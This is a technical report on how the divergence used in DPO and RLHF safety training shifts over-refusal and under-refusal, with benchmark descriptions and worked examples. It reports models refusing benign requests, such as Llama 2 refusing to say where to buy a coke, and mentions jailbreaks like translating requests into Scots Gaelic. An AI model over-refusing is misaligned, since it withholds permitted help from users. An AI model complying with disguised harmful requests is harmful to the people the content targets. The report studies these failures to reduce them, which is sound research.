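# How the choice of divergence affects over-refusal and under-refusal in aligned language models

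## Refusal errors and the three places a divergence enters training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers who want the model to refuse harmful requests train it to make refusals more probable on those requests. Most of their training methods contain a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is one form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but since 2023 several research groups have used other divergences instead. Whether this change affects how often the trained model wrongly refuses or wrongly complies depends on how each mistake is defined and where in training the divergence is used.

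Over-refusal means refusing a benign request. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke. The model refused, citing "a harmful and illegal request", apparently because it mistook the soft drink for the drug. Under-refusal means complying with a harmful request. For example, a model under-refuses if it complies with a test item in *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), that supplies a voter's profile and requests a personal email persuading her that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes.

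A model can avoid all under-refusal by refusing everything, or all over-refusal by answering everything, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024 and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of toxic prompts a model refused and the share of safe prompts it refused. Those models differed mostly in how readily they refused prompts of either kind.

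### Measuring the two errors

The over-refusal rate is the share of benign test prompts that a model refuses. Models rarely refuse ordinary prompts, so the benchmarks use benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, all handwritten, in ten types that include homonyms, figures of speech and violence in video games. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

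Cui and colleagues automated this work using Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, to write toxic prompts and rewrite each of them into benign ones. Three other models then voted to remove the rewrites that were still harmful. The resulting dataset, OR-Bench, has 80,000 benign prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. A third set comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. WildJailbreak's 210 benign test prompts have the form of a jailbreak without the harmful intent.

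An under-refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers. HarmBench uses a close relative, the attack success rate (ASR): the percentage of test cases, often disguised ones, that draw the harmful behaviour from the model, with a classifier as judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many earlier studies had counted any non-refusal as a success. One such study had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 merely by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own benchmark grades each response instead:

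score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no useful content. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 compared with human judgments on the same scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01.

| Benchmark | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
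| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 200 |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 (about 1,000 in the hard subset) | 600 |
| WildJailbreak test sets | 210 | 2,000 |
| HarmBench | none | 510 (400 in text, 110 with an image) |
| StrongREJECT | none | 313 |

Papers that use the same benchmark share its prompts but may grade responses differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the generated response alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the phrase-matching graders used in earlier work. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the safest comparisons are between models that one team trained and graded in the same way.

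*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison on small open models. Its method moves a model's next-token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself that has been given a safety instruction. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful responses, and the last two give the percentage of refusals. Lower is better in all five.

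| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, safe | WildJailbreak, benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, before | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after | 4.4 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 35.7 | 5.3 | 41.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 11.3 |

Safety training did not make the larger model over-refuse on XSTest, but it raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's benign prompts from 0.5% to 11.3%. The flat XSTest score is weak evidence that over-refusal has not changed, because XSTest has become easy. Cui and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3 70B handled nearly all of it. The WildJailbreak set is small, with only 210 prompts, so each prompt is worth about half a percentage point and a rate near 10% has a standard error of about two points. That error is small compared with the rise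 after safety training, but large compared with many of the differences between one divergence and another.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor compliance

All of these rates assume that a response either refuses or complies, but many responses do neither. Röttger and colleagues needed a third label, partial refusal, for replies that decline to discuss killing time at the airport and then suggest ways to pass it. They chose to count replies that offer only an alternative, such as decorating the piñata instead of smashing it, as full refusals. Cui and colleagues call refusal a "false binary" and ask for finer definitions.

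OpenAI has since built its training around the middle ground. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts with two prompts that ask for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Because both asked for the same information, at least one response had to be wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in one of three ways: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and omits operational detail, or a refusal with reasons and alternatives. The reward is the response's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. When two models differed only in this part of training, the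 safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. The related-work section of *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) describes a growing line of research that moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

A refuse-or-comply grader cannot classify a safe completion well. For example, GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics prompt withholds the figures, points to the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A strict grader counts this answer as an over-refusal if the test set labels the prompt benign, and as a success if it labels the prompt harmful.

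Experiments on divergences can have the problem in their training targets as well as in their graders. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the instruction for harmful prompts forbids a safer version, an academic discussion or partial compliance, and requires only a brief refusal. The results therefore concern hard refusals and may not carry over to a model that has learned to answer in part.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

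Safety training usually begins with a model that already follows instructions. A frozen copy of this model is the reference model, π_ref, and the copy that training updates is the trained model, π.

The training signal often comes from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In compliance–refusal data, the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. For a benign prompt, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal.

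Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how such pairs become a training objective. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model r that gives each response a score. It assumes that the probability of preferring y_w to y_l depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

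The second stage trains the model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over the trained model's own responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departure from π_ref. A large β keeps π close to π_ref, while a small one lets the reward dominate. Without the penalty, the model could put all its probability on whatever response the reward model overrates.

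This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

so the trained model itself can stand in for the reward model. Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one takes the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

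L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

At the first step of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 on every pair. Training then lowers the loss by increasing the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss has no separate KL term, but the KL penalty is the reason it uses the logarithms of the two ratios of π to π_ref. A different penalty would give a different function of those ratios. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss for other divergences and calls this generalisation f-DPO.

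### The f-divergences and their tails

KL is one member of a large family. Write q for a fixed distribution, such as the reference model's, and u for the ratio π(y)/q(y) between the probabilities that the trained model and q give to a response y. An f-divergence is

D_f(π, q) = Σ q(y) · f(π(y)/q(y))

with the sum over all responses, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The function f, known as the generator, puts a cost on each ratio. A ratio of 2 means that training has doubled a response's probability relative to q, and a ratio near 0 means that the response has all but disappeared.

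KL is not symmetric, so it has two directions. KL(a ‖ b) averages log(a/b) over a. Forward KL is KL(fixed distribution ‖ trained model), which averages over the fixed distribution. Reverse KL is KL(trained model ‖ fixed distribution), which averages over the trained model's outputs. The penalty in the RLHF objective is reverse KL.

The table uses the generators that Wang and colleagues list, with natural logarithms. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because both distributions sum to one. The cost columns use the multiple that makes each f flat at u = 1, so that the rows are comparable. The alpha family has a parameter α between 0 and 1, and becomes reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1. The last two columns use α = ½.

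| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Cost as u → 0 | Cost as u → ∞ | Cost at u = 0.01 | Cost at u = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | u log u | levels off at 1 | grows like u log u | 0.94 | 362 |
| Forward KL | −log u | grows without limit, like −log u | grows like u | 3.62 | 94 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | levels off at log 2 ≈ 0.69 | grows like 0.69u | 0.64 | 64 |
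| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | levels off at 1 | grows like u² | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| Alpha family | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | levels off at 1/(1−α) | grows like u/α | 1.62 | 162 |

Each penalty is multiplied by q(y), which limits the effect of the large figures at u = 100, because a response can become 100 times likelier only if its probability started at 1% or less. The rows still differ greatly. Only forward KL has an unlimited penalty for making a response vanish. Chi-squared has by far the highest penalty for making a rare response common, and Jensen–Shannon has the lowest penalty in both tails.

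Slopes matter too, because training follows gradients. As u approaches 0, the reverse KL penalty stays finite but its slope goes to minus infinity, as do the slopes of Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family. Chi-squared instead has a slope of −2 at zero. The cancellation of Z(x) that makes DPO workable therefore carries over to f-DPO for the other four rows, but the proof by Wang and colleagues does not cover plain chi-squared.

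### Penalty, target and gap

So far this report has treated the divergence only as a penalty for departing from the reference model. Papers on safety training also use it in two other ways, often with the same names for all three.

When the divergence is a penalty, training balances it against a reward. The model settles where the increase in the penalty would offset any further gain in reward, so changing f generally changes the trained model, even if the model is flexible enough to represent any distribution.

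When the divergence is used as a loss for matching a target, no other term competes with it, and training aims to bring it to zero. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Their simplest target is a pretrained model's distribution with every text that breaks a rule removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In distillation, the target is a teacher model, and the loss compares its next-token probabilities with those of the model being trained. If the trained model can reproduce the target exactly, every divergence has the same optimum, the target itself. The choice of divergence matters only when the model cannot reproduce the target exactly, or when one divergence makes the target easier to learn than another does.

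The penalty and the target coincide when both use reverse KL. Maximising reward minus β times the reverse KL from π_ref is the same problem as minimising the reverse KL from the distribution π* given above, because the two objectives differ only by a factor of −β and a constant. RLHF is therefore already a form of target matching with an implicit target, as Go and colleagues point out. This identity relies on the logarithm in reverse KL, so with a chi-squared penalty the objective does not, in general, become a chi-squared divergence from some target.

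The third use of a divergence is to measure the gap between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The trained model is not one of the distributions compared. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result that several preference losses amount to estimates of this divergence. Minimising the loss raises the estimate until it reaches the true divergence, so training maximises the estimate, whereas the other two uses call for minimising a divergence.

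Take one benign prompt, how to kill a Python process, and lump all responses into refusals and answers. Suppose the reference model refuses 30% of the time and a teacher refuses 2% of the time. In the data for this prompt, suppose 5% of chosen responses and 80% of rejected ones are refusals. Now let training improve the model, so that its refusal rate falls from 10% to 2%. The quantity that a paper might call "reverse KL" does three different things:

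| Job | What "reverse KL" refers to | Model refuses 10% | Model refuses 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | KL(trained model ‖ reference model) | 0.116 | 0.276 |
| Target | KL(trained model ‖ teacher) | 0.084 | 0 |
| Gap | KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 1.906 | 1.906 |

The penalty more than doubles, because the model has moved further from its starting point. The distance to the teacher drops to zero. The gap does not change, because training does not alter the data. A claim that reverse KL reduces over-refusal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where in training the divergence is used.

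The same function can also have different names in different papers. In the table by Wang and colleagues, u log u is the generator of reverse KL, because u is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. Haldar and colleagues call the same function, t ln t, "KL" and call −ln t "Reverse KL", because their t is the chosen distribution divided by the rejected one. Both tables are correct under their own definitions, but a reader who carries a result from one to the other by name will apply it to the wrong divergence. From here on, "forward" and "reverse" apply only where the trained model is on one side. For the gap in the data, the notation shows both sides, as in KL(chosen ‖ rejected).

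### No divergence contains a term for refusal

The same figures also fit a harmful prompt if the reference model *complies* 30% of the time and the teacher 2%, training cuts the model's compliance from 10% to 2%, and refusals and answers are swapped in the data. Every entry in the table stays the same, but training now reduces under-refusal instead of over-refusal.

No f-divergence depends on what the responses say. Each is a sum over responses in which every term depends only on two probabilities, so shuffling the content among the responses doesn't change the total. The DPO loss has the same property. If the chosen and rejected labels are swapped throughout a set of compliance–refusal data, the loss will train a model just as smoothly to help with harmful requests and refuse benign ones.

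A divergence can therefore affect refusals only through the distributions that go into it: the reference model, the teacher, or the data (including any reward model learned from the data). For example, Fu and colleagues' loss has one sum over harmful prompts and one over benign prompts, with the same KL formula in each. Apart from the prompts, the sums differ only in the instruction the teacher is given first, which is to refuse in the harmful case and to help in the benign case.

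The choice of divergence still matters. Chi-squared puts a very large penalty on any response that the reference model almost never gave. If the reference model almost never refuses benign requests, chi-squared penalizes new over-refusals. If it also almost never refuses harmful requests, chi-squared penalizes the refusals that safety training is meant to add.

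## The view that the penalty for leaving the reference model sets the balance

The reward makes some responses more likely, and the penalty determines how far each response's probability can move from the reference model's. The shape of the penalty should therefore affect how many refusals training adds, and on which prompts. Some practical advice assumes this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reverse KL as "Good for safety (conservative)" and recommends Jensen–Shannon for a model that has become too conservative. But a conservative penalty only keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it holds refusals down if the reference model rarely refuses. Finding out which error a penalty favours requires solving the penalised objective.

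### From the penalty to the f-DPO loss

For a single prompt, write u(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y))

Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability, ε, from response b to response a. The expected reward changes by ε(r(a) − r(b)). The penalty changes by εβ(f'(u(a)) − f'(u(b))), where f' is the slope of f. At the best possible model no such move helps, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of responses that both have some probability. The quantity r(y) − βf'(u(y)) is then the same for all of them. Calling it λ gives the optimality condition:

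f'(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Like Z(x) in the DPO derivation, it disappears when one subtracts the condition for the rejected response from the condition for the chosen one:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βf'(u_w) − βf'(u_l)

Substituting this difference into the formula for the probability of preferring y_w to y_l gives the f-DPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(βf'(u_w) − βf'(u_l))]

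For reverse KL, f'(u) is log u + 1, and the ones cancel, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Any other divergence changes only f', known as the link function. The last row of the table is a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL that the χPO method uses.

| Penalty | Link function f'(u) | Value as u → 0 | Value as u → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | 0 |
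| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | log 2 |
| Alpha family | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | 1/α |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | ∞ |
| χPO's mixture | u + log u | −∞ | ∞ |

Three of the link functions, those for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and alpha-divergence, level off as u grows, so making the chosen response more likely can lower the loss only so far. If the data imply a large difference in reward, most of it has to come from making the rejected response very unlikely.

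The argument above applies only when both responses have some probability. If the best model gives response b no probability, none can be moved from b to a, and the equality can fail. A slope of −∞ at zero rules out a best model that gives b no probability, because moving a tiny amount of probability to b would then reduce the penalty by an unlimited amount per unit moved. Wang and colleagues prove this using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard rules for optimising under inequality constraints.

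Chi-squared fails the test because its slope at zero is finite (−2). Suppose the reference model refuses a benign prompt 2% of the time and the reward favours answering. If the trained model never refuses, u is 0 for refusals and 1/0.98 for answers, and the two values of f' differ by 2.04. Any reward difference above 2.04β therefore produces the same model, one that never refuses. DPO depends on recovering the reward from the model, which is impossible here because differences of 3β and 30β give the same model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any smooth f, convex or not, whose slope has a limit at zero, DPO's derivation works if and only if that limit is −∞.

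### What f-DPO studies have measured

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured how accurately it reproduced the preferences and how varied its responses were. Accuracy was 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon, between 57% and 62% with three alpha-divergences, and 54.3% with forward KL. Diversity followed the opposite order, with forward KL producing the most varied responses and reverse KL the least. They did not measure refusals, and although some of the preferences concern harmful requests, the accuracy figure doesn't separate wrongly preferred refusals from wrongly preferred answers.

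The ranking also depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged the Jensen–Shannon model better than the reverse KL model. In another experiment, a larger β limited the damage that training did to calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Later work has mostly kept to similar measures. *DPO Kernels* (Das, Trivedy et al., 2025) comes closest to a safety test. It combines seven divergences with several other changes to the DPO loss and reports an F1 score for "safety". One of those changes passes the comparison between the two responses through a radial basis function. With that change, the safety score stayed high for all seven divergences, while scores for truthfulness and instruction following varied. This is weak evidence that the divergence matters little for safety. But an F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms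 into one number, so two models could score the same while one over-refuses and the other under-refuses.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared penalties in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On unfamiliar tasks, reverse KL did worse than no penalty, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of the penalised objective for the whole family of f-divergences. The survey by Liu and colleagues groups the divergence variants of DPO under diversity and generalisation, and covers safety constraints separately. None of these works reports how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones under different penalties. The case that the penalty sets the balance between these two errors therefore rests on the mathematics for now.

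### χPO and the cost of large ratios

The most developed argument for changing the penalty concerns overoptimization. A reward model trained on limited data is unreliable on responses that are rare in that data. If it overrates some of them, training will make them common, and real quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Over-refusal can arise this way, because a reward model trained on data in which refusals are preferred for harmful prompts may also overrate refusals on benign prompts that look similar.

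*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL is too weak to prevent this and that chi-squared is better suited. Because pure chi-squared fails the condition at zero, the paper adds reverse KL to it. The combined generator is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its slope is the link function u + log u. The logarithm makes the slope −∞ at zero, and the linear term restrains large ratios. The method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code and also limits the difference between the two link values.

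The linear term raises the reward needed to make a rare response common. Doubling a response's ratio from 10 to 20 takes an extra reward of 0.69β under reverse KL and 10.69β under χPO. Huang and colleagues use this to bound the ratio in the optimal model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL, but only about 1 + R/β under χPO's mixture.

The choice of divergence has a large effect on refusals when the reference model rarely refuses. Suppose it refuses a benign prompt 2% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores refusing 5β higher than answering. By the optimality condition, the best model refuses 75% of the time under reverse KL and 9% under χPO's mixture. The figures are the same if the prompt is harmful and the extra reward for refusing is correct, so under the mixture the model complies with the harmful prompt 91% of the time. The strong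 penalty on rare responses is therefore a defence against over-refusal only if the reference model already refuses harmful prompts reasonably often, or if a lower β compensates.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee against overoptimization has the same dependence on the reference model. It compares χPO's model with any other model π* that one might have hoped to learn. The number of preference pairs needed to come within ε of that model's true reward is roughly proportional to C/ε², where

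C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/π_ref(y)

averaged over prompts. C is 1 if π* equals the reference model and grows as π* favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the worst C among all the models that training could produce, even if the model one wants is close to the reference. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which χPO's shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/√n with n pairs, while DPO's shrinks only like 1/log n for any choice of β.

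For a model that refuses a harmful prompt 95% of the time, C is about 9 if the reference model refuses it 10% of the time, and about 90 if the reference model refuses it 1% of the time. For a model that never refuses a benign prompt that the reference model refuses 2% of the time, C is 1.02. By this measure, removing a few unwanted refusals takes far less data than adding refusals to a model that almost never refuses.

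The guarantee also assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model. If that model refuses 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will contain one refusal and one answer. People who build datasets of compliance–refusal pairs usually avoid this shortage by taking refusals from elsewhere, but the guarantee doesn't cover such data.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a common setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes at the same β, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The experiment supports the claim about overoptimization, but applying it to refusals is an inference, since the summarisation task included no requests to refuse.

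### Two prompts and two answers

All the penalties can be compared in a small example with two prompts, one harmful and one a benign look-alike. Each response is either a refusal or a compliant answer, and all responses of the same kind to the same prompt earn the same reward. The reference model refuses the harmful prompt 10% of the time and the benign one 2% of the time. Refusing earns more reward than complying on both prompts, which is correct for the harmful prompt but a mistake for the benign one. The difference in reward is 6 on the harmful prompt and 1 on the benign one. For each penalty, β is chosen so that the optimal model refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time.

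Write p for the trained model's refusal rate and q for the reference model's. Subtracting the optimality condition for answers from the one for refusals gives

f'(p/q) − f'((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = (reward for refusing − reward for answering)/β

With reverse KL, the log-odds of refusing rise by the reward difference divided by β. On the harmful prompt, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, whose natural logarithm is 5.14, so β is 6/5.14, or 1.17. On the benign prompt, the reward difference is one sixth as large, so the odds rise by a factor of 2.36, the sixth root of 171, and the refusal rate goes from 2% to 4.6%.

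Forward KL gives a very different result. Its link function is −1/u, so it mainly penalizes making answers rare. On the harmful prompt, compliance has to fall from 90% to 5%, a factor of 18, and the left side of the equation comes to 17.9. One sixth of that, 2.98, is enough to cut the rate of answering the benign prompt by a factor of three, from 98% to about 33%. Forward KL penalizes the last part of the fall in harmful compliance so heavily that β must be very low, and at that β even a weak mistaken reward outweighs the penalty on the benign prompt.

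The second and third columns of the table use the β that gives 95% refusal on the harmful prompt. The last two columns use β = 1.17 for every penalty. The alpha-divergence has α = ½.

| Penalty | β for 95% harmful refusal | Benign refusal at that β | Harmful refusal at β = 1.17 | Benign refusal at β = 1.17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 1.17 | 4.6% | 95.0% | 4.6% |
| χPO's mixture | 0.41 | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.9% |
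| Chi-squared | 0.32 | 5.1% | 33.1% | 2.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.11 | 7.2% | 99.5% | 34.4% |
| Alpha-divergence | 0.77 | 12.3% | 89.3% | 5.7% |
| Forward KL | 0.34 | 67.5% | 82.9% | 9.1% |

When refusal rates on harmful prompts are matched, the over-refusal rates for reverse KL and the two penalties containing chi-squared are within half a percentage point of one another. Detecting a difference that small would require many thousands of test prompts. Jensen–Shannon is moderately worse, and forward KL is far worse. Within the alpha family, over-refusal rises with α, from 6.5% at α = 0.3 to 12.3% at 0.5 and 36.6% at 0.7.

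### Why an equal β is not an equal penalty

A team that kept β at 1.17 for every divergence would reach different conclusions. Chi-squared would have the lowest over-refusal rate, 2.8%, but only because it had barely changed the model, which would still comply with the harmful prompt two thirds of the time. Jensen–Shannon would over-refuse nearly four times as often as forward KL, whereas with harmful refusals matched, forward KL over-refuses nine times as often as Jensen–Shannon.

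A value of β can only be interpreted together with the function f that it multiplies. Doubling f has the same effect as doubling β. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with a factor of ½ and Wang and colleagues define it without one, so the same β gives half the penalty under Huang's definition. Rescaling f would not make β comparable across divergences, because their penalties also differ in shape. A conversion that matched two penalties for a reference model that refuses 10% of the time would fail for one that refuses 1%.

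The advice to switch from reverse KL to Jensen–Shannon when a model is too conservative can make the problem worse if "too conservative" means that the model refuses too many benign requests. In the example, switching at the same β loosens the penalty, so the model moves further from the reference. Since the reward favours refusing, the model then refuses more harmful requests but also more benign ones.

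A fair experiment would train each penalty at several values of β and plot the refusal rate on benign requests against the refusal rate on harmful ones. One penalty is better than another only if it refuses fewer benign requests at the same rate of harmful refusal. Wang and colleagues report one accuracy figure per divergence and took their training configuration from the original DPO work. Some of the 13-point gap between reverse KL and forward KL may therefore reflect the strength of the penalty rather than its form.

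### The size of the reward's mistake

Even with harmful refusals matched, the ranking of the penalties depends on how wrong the reward is on the benign prompt. The next table keeps refusal of the harmful prompt at 95% and changes only the reward for the benign one. In the first column of figures, the reward is wrongly higher for refusing the benign prompt, by half the reward difference on the harmful prompt. The second column repeats the original case. In the last column, the reward is correctly higher for answering, by one sixth of the reward difference on the harmful prompt.

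| Penalty | Mistake half as strong | Mistake one sixth as strong | Reward correctly favours answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 21.1% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| χPO's mixture | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Chi-squared | 11.3% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 70.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Alpha-divergence | 78.2% | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| Forward KL | 89.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

Chi-squared works better than reverse KL when the reward model's mistake is large. A refusal rate of 21% is more than ten times the reference model's 2%, and chi-squared penalizes ratios of that size heavily. Huang and colleagues have this setting in mind, where the reward model is badly wrong about a rare response. When the mistake is small, the ratios stay low and chi-squared has no advantage.

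When the reward is right, every penalty brings over-refusal below 1%, and forward KL lowers it more than reverse KL. If the reward treats refusing and answering the benign prompt as equally good, the refusal rate stays at 2% under all six penalties. In this example, over-refusal rises above the reference model's rate only if the reward mistakenly favours refusing. The penalty determines how much a reward mistake of a given size changes the refusal rate, but it doesn't set the balance between over-refusal and under-refusal by itself.

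### When training misses the optimum

These figures describe the best possible model for a given reward and penalty. An actual DPO run trains on two responses to each prompt, and its loss depends only on how the probabilities of those two have changed from the reference model, not on how the remaining probability is spread over other responses.

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt in two common ways, each with a probability of 40%, and complies the remaining 20% of the time. The preference data favour the first refusal over the second. One trained model gives the first refusal a probability of 80% and the second 8%, so it complies 12% of the time. Another gives them 20% and 2%, so it complies 78% of the time. In both models, the ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability is ten times higher for the first refusal than for the second. The DPO loss is therefore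 the same for both, although the first model is safer than the reference model and the second is much more dangerous.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that real training can lower the probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves, which they call likelihood displacement. To rule out complicated causes, they trained three small models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "No", "Never" and "Maybe".

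Their explanation starts from how a language model represents words. Each word has a vector, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are close in meaning, most of what they share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word, and a word of opposite meaning can happen to lie along it. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts the effect from the model's internal vectors, or hidden embeddings. Add up the hidden embeddings along each response to get H⁺ for the preferred one and H⁻ for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is then

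CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Across three models, groups of training pairs with higher scores showed larger falls in the probability of preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

For the safety test, Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a judge model labelled them. The researchers preferred refusals to answers and used a separate reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. DPO then cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,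 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The data contained no benign prompts and no reward for being helpful, so the change can't be a trade between over-refusal and under-refusal.

A fall of 41 points in the wrong direction is far larger than the differences between most of the penalties in the two-answer example. It means that we cannot infer a trained model's refusal rate from the optimality condition, although it doesn't refute the algebra, which assumes a reward defined for every response and a model that reaches the optimum. Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty has other difficulties. Wang and colleagues found that adding forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to the reward made training unstable because the size of the penalty fluctuated so much.

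### Remedies for likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues' main remedy is to filter the training data without changing the divergence. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two answers. Training on a separate set of responses labelled by human raters also avoided the problem. Displacement is therefore a greater danger when an already cautious model writes both responses than in compliance–refusal data, where each pair contains one refusal and one answer.

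Another remedy adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the same experiments, this also stopped the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. Huang and colleagues show that such a term does not, in general, protect against overoptimization, and that it also fails in the case they constructed to separate χPO from DPO.

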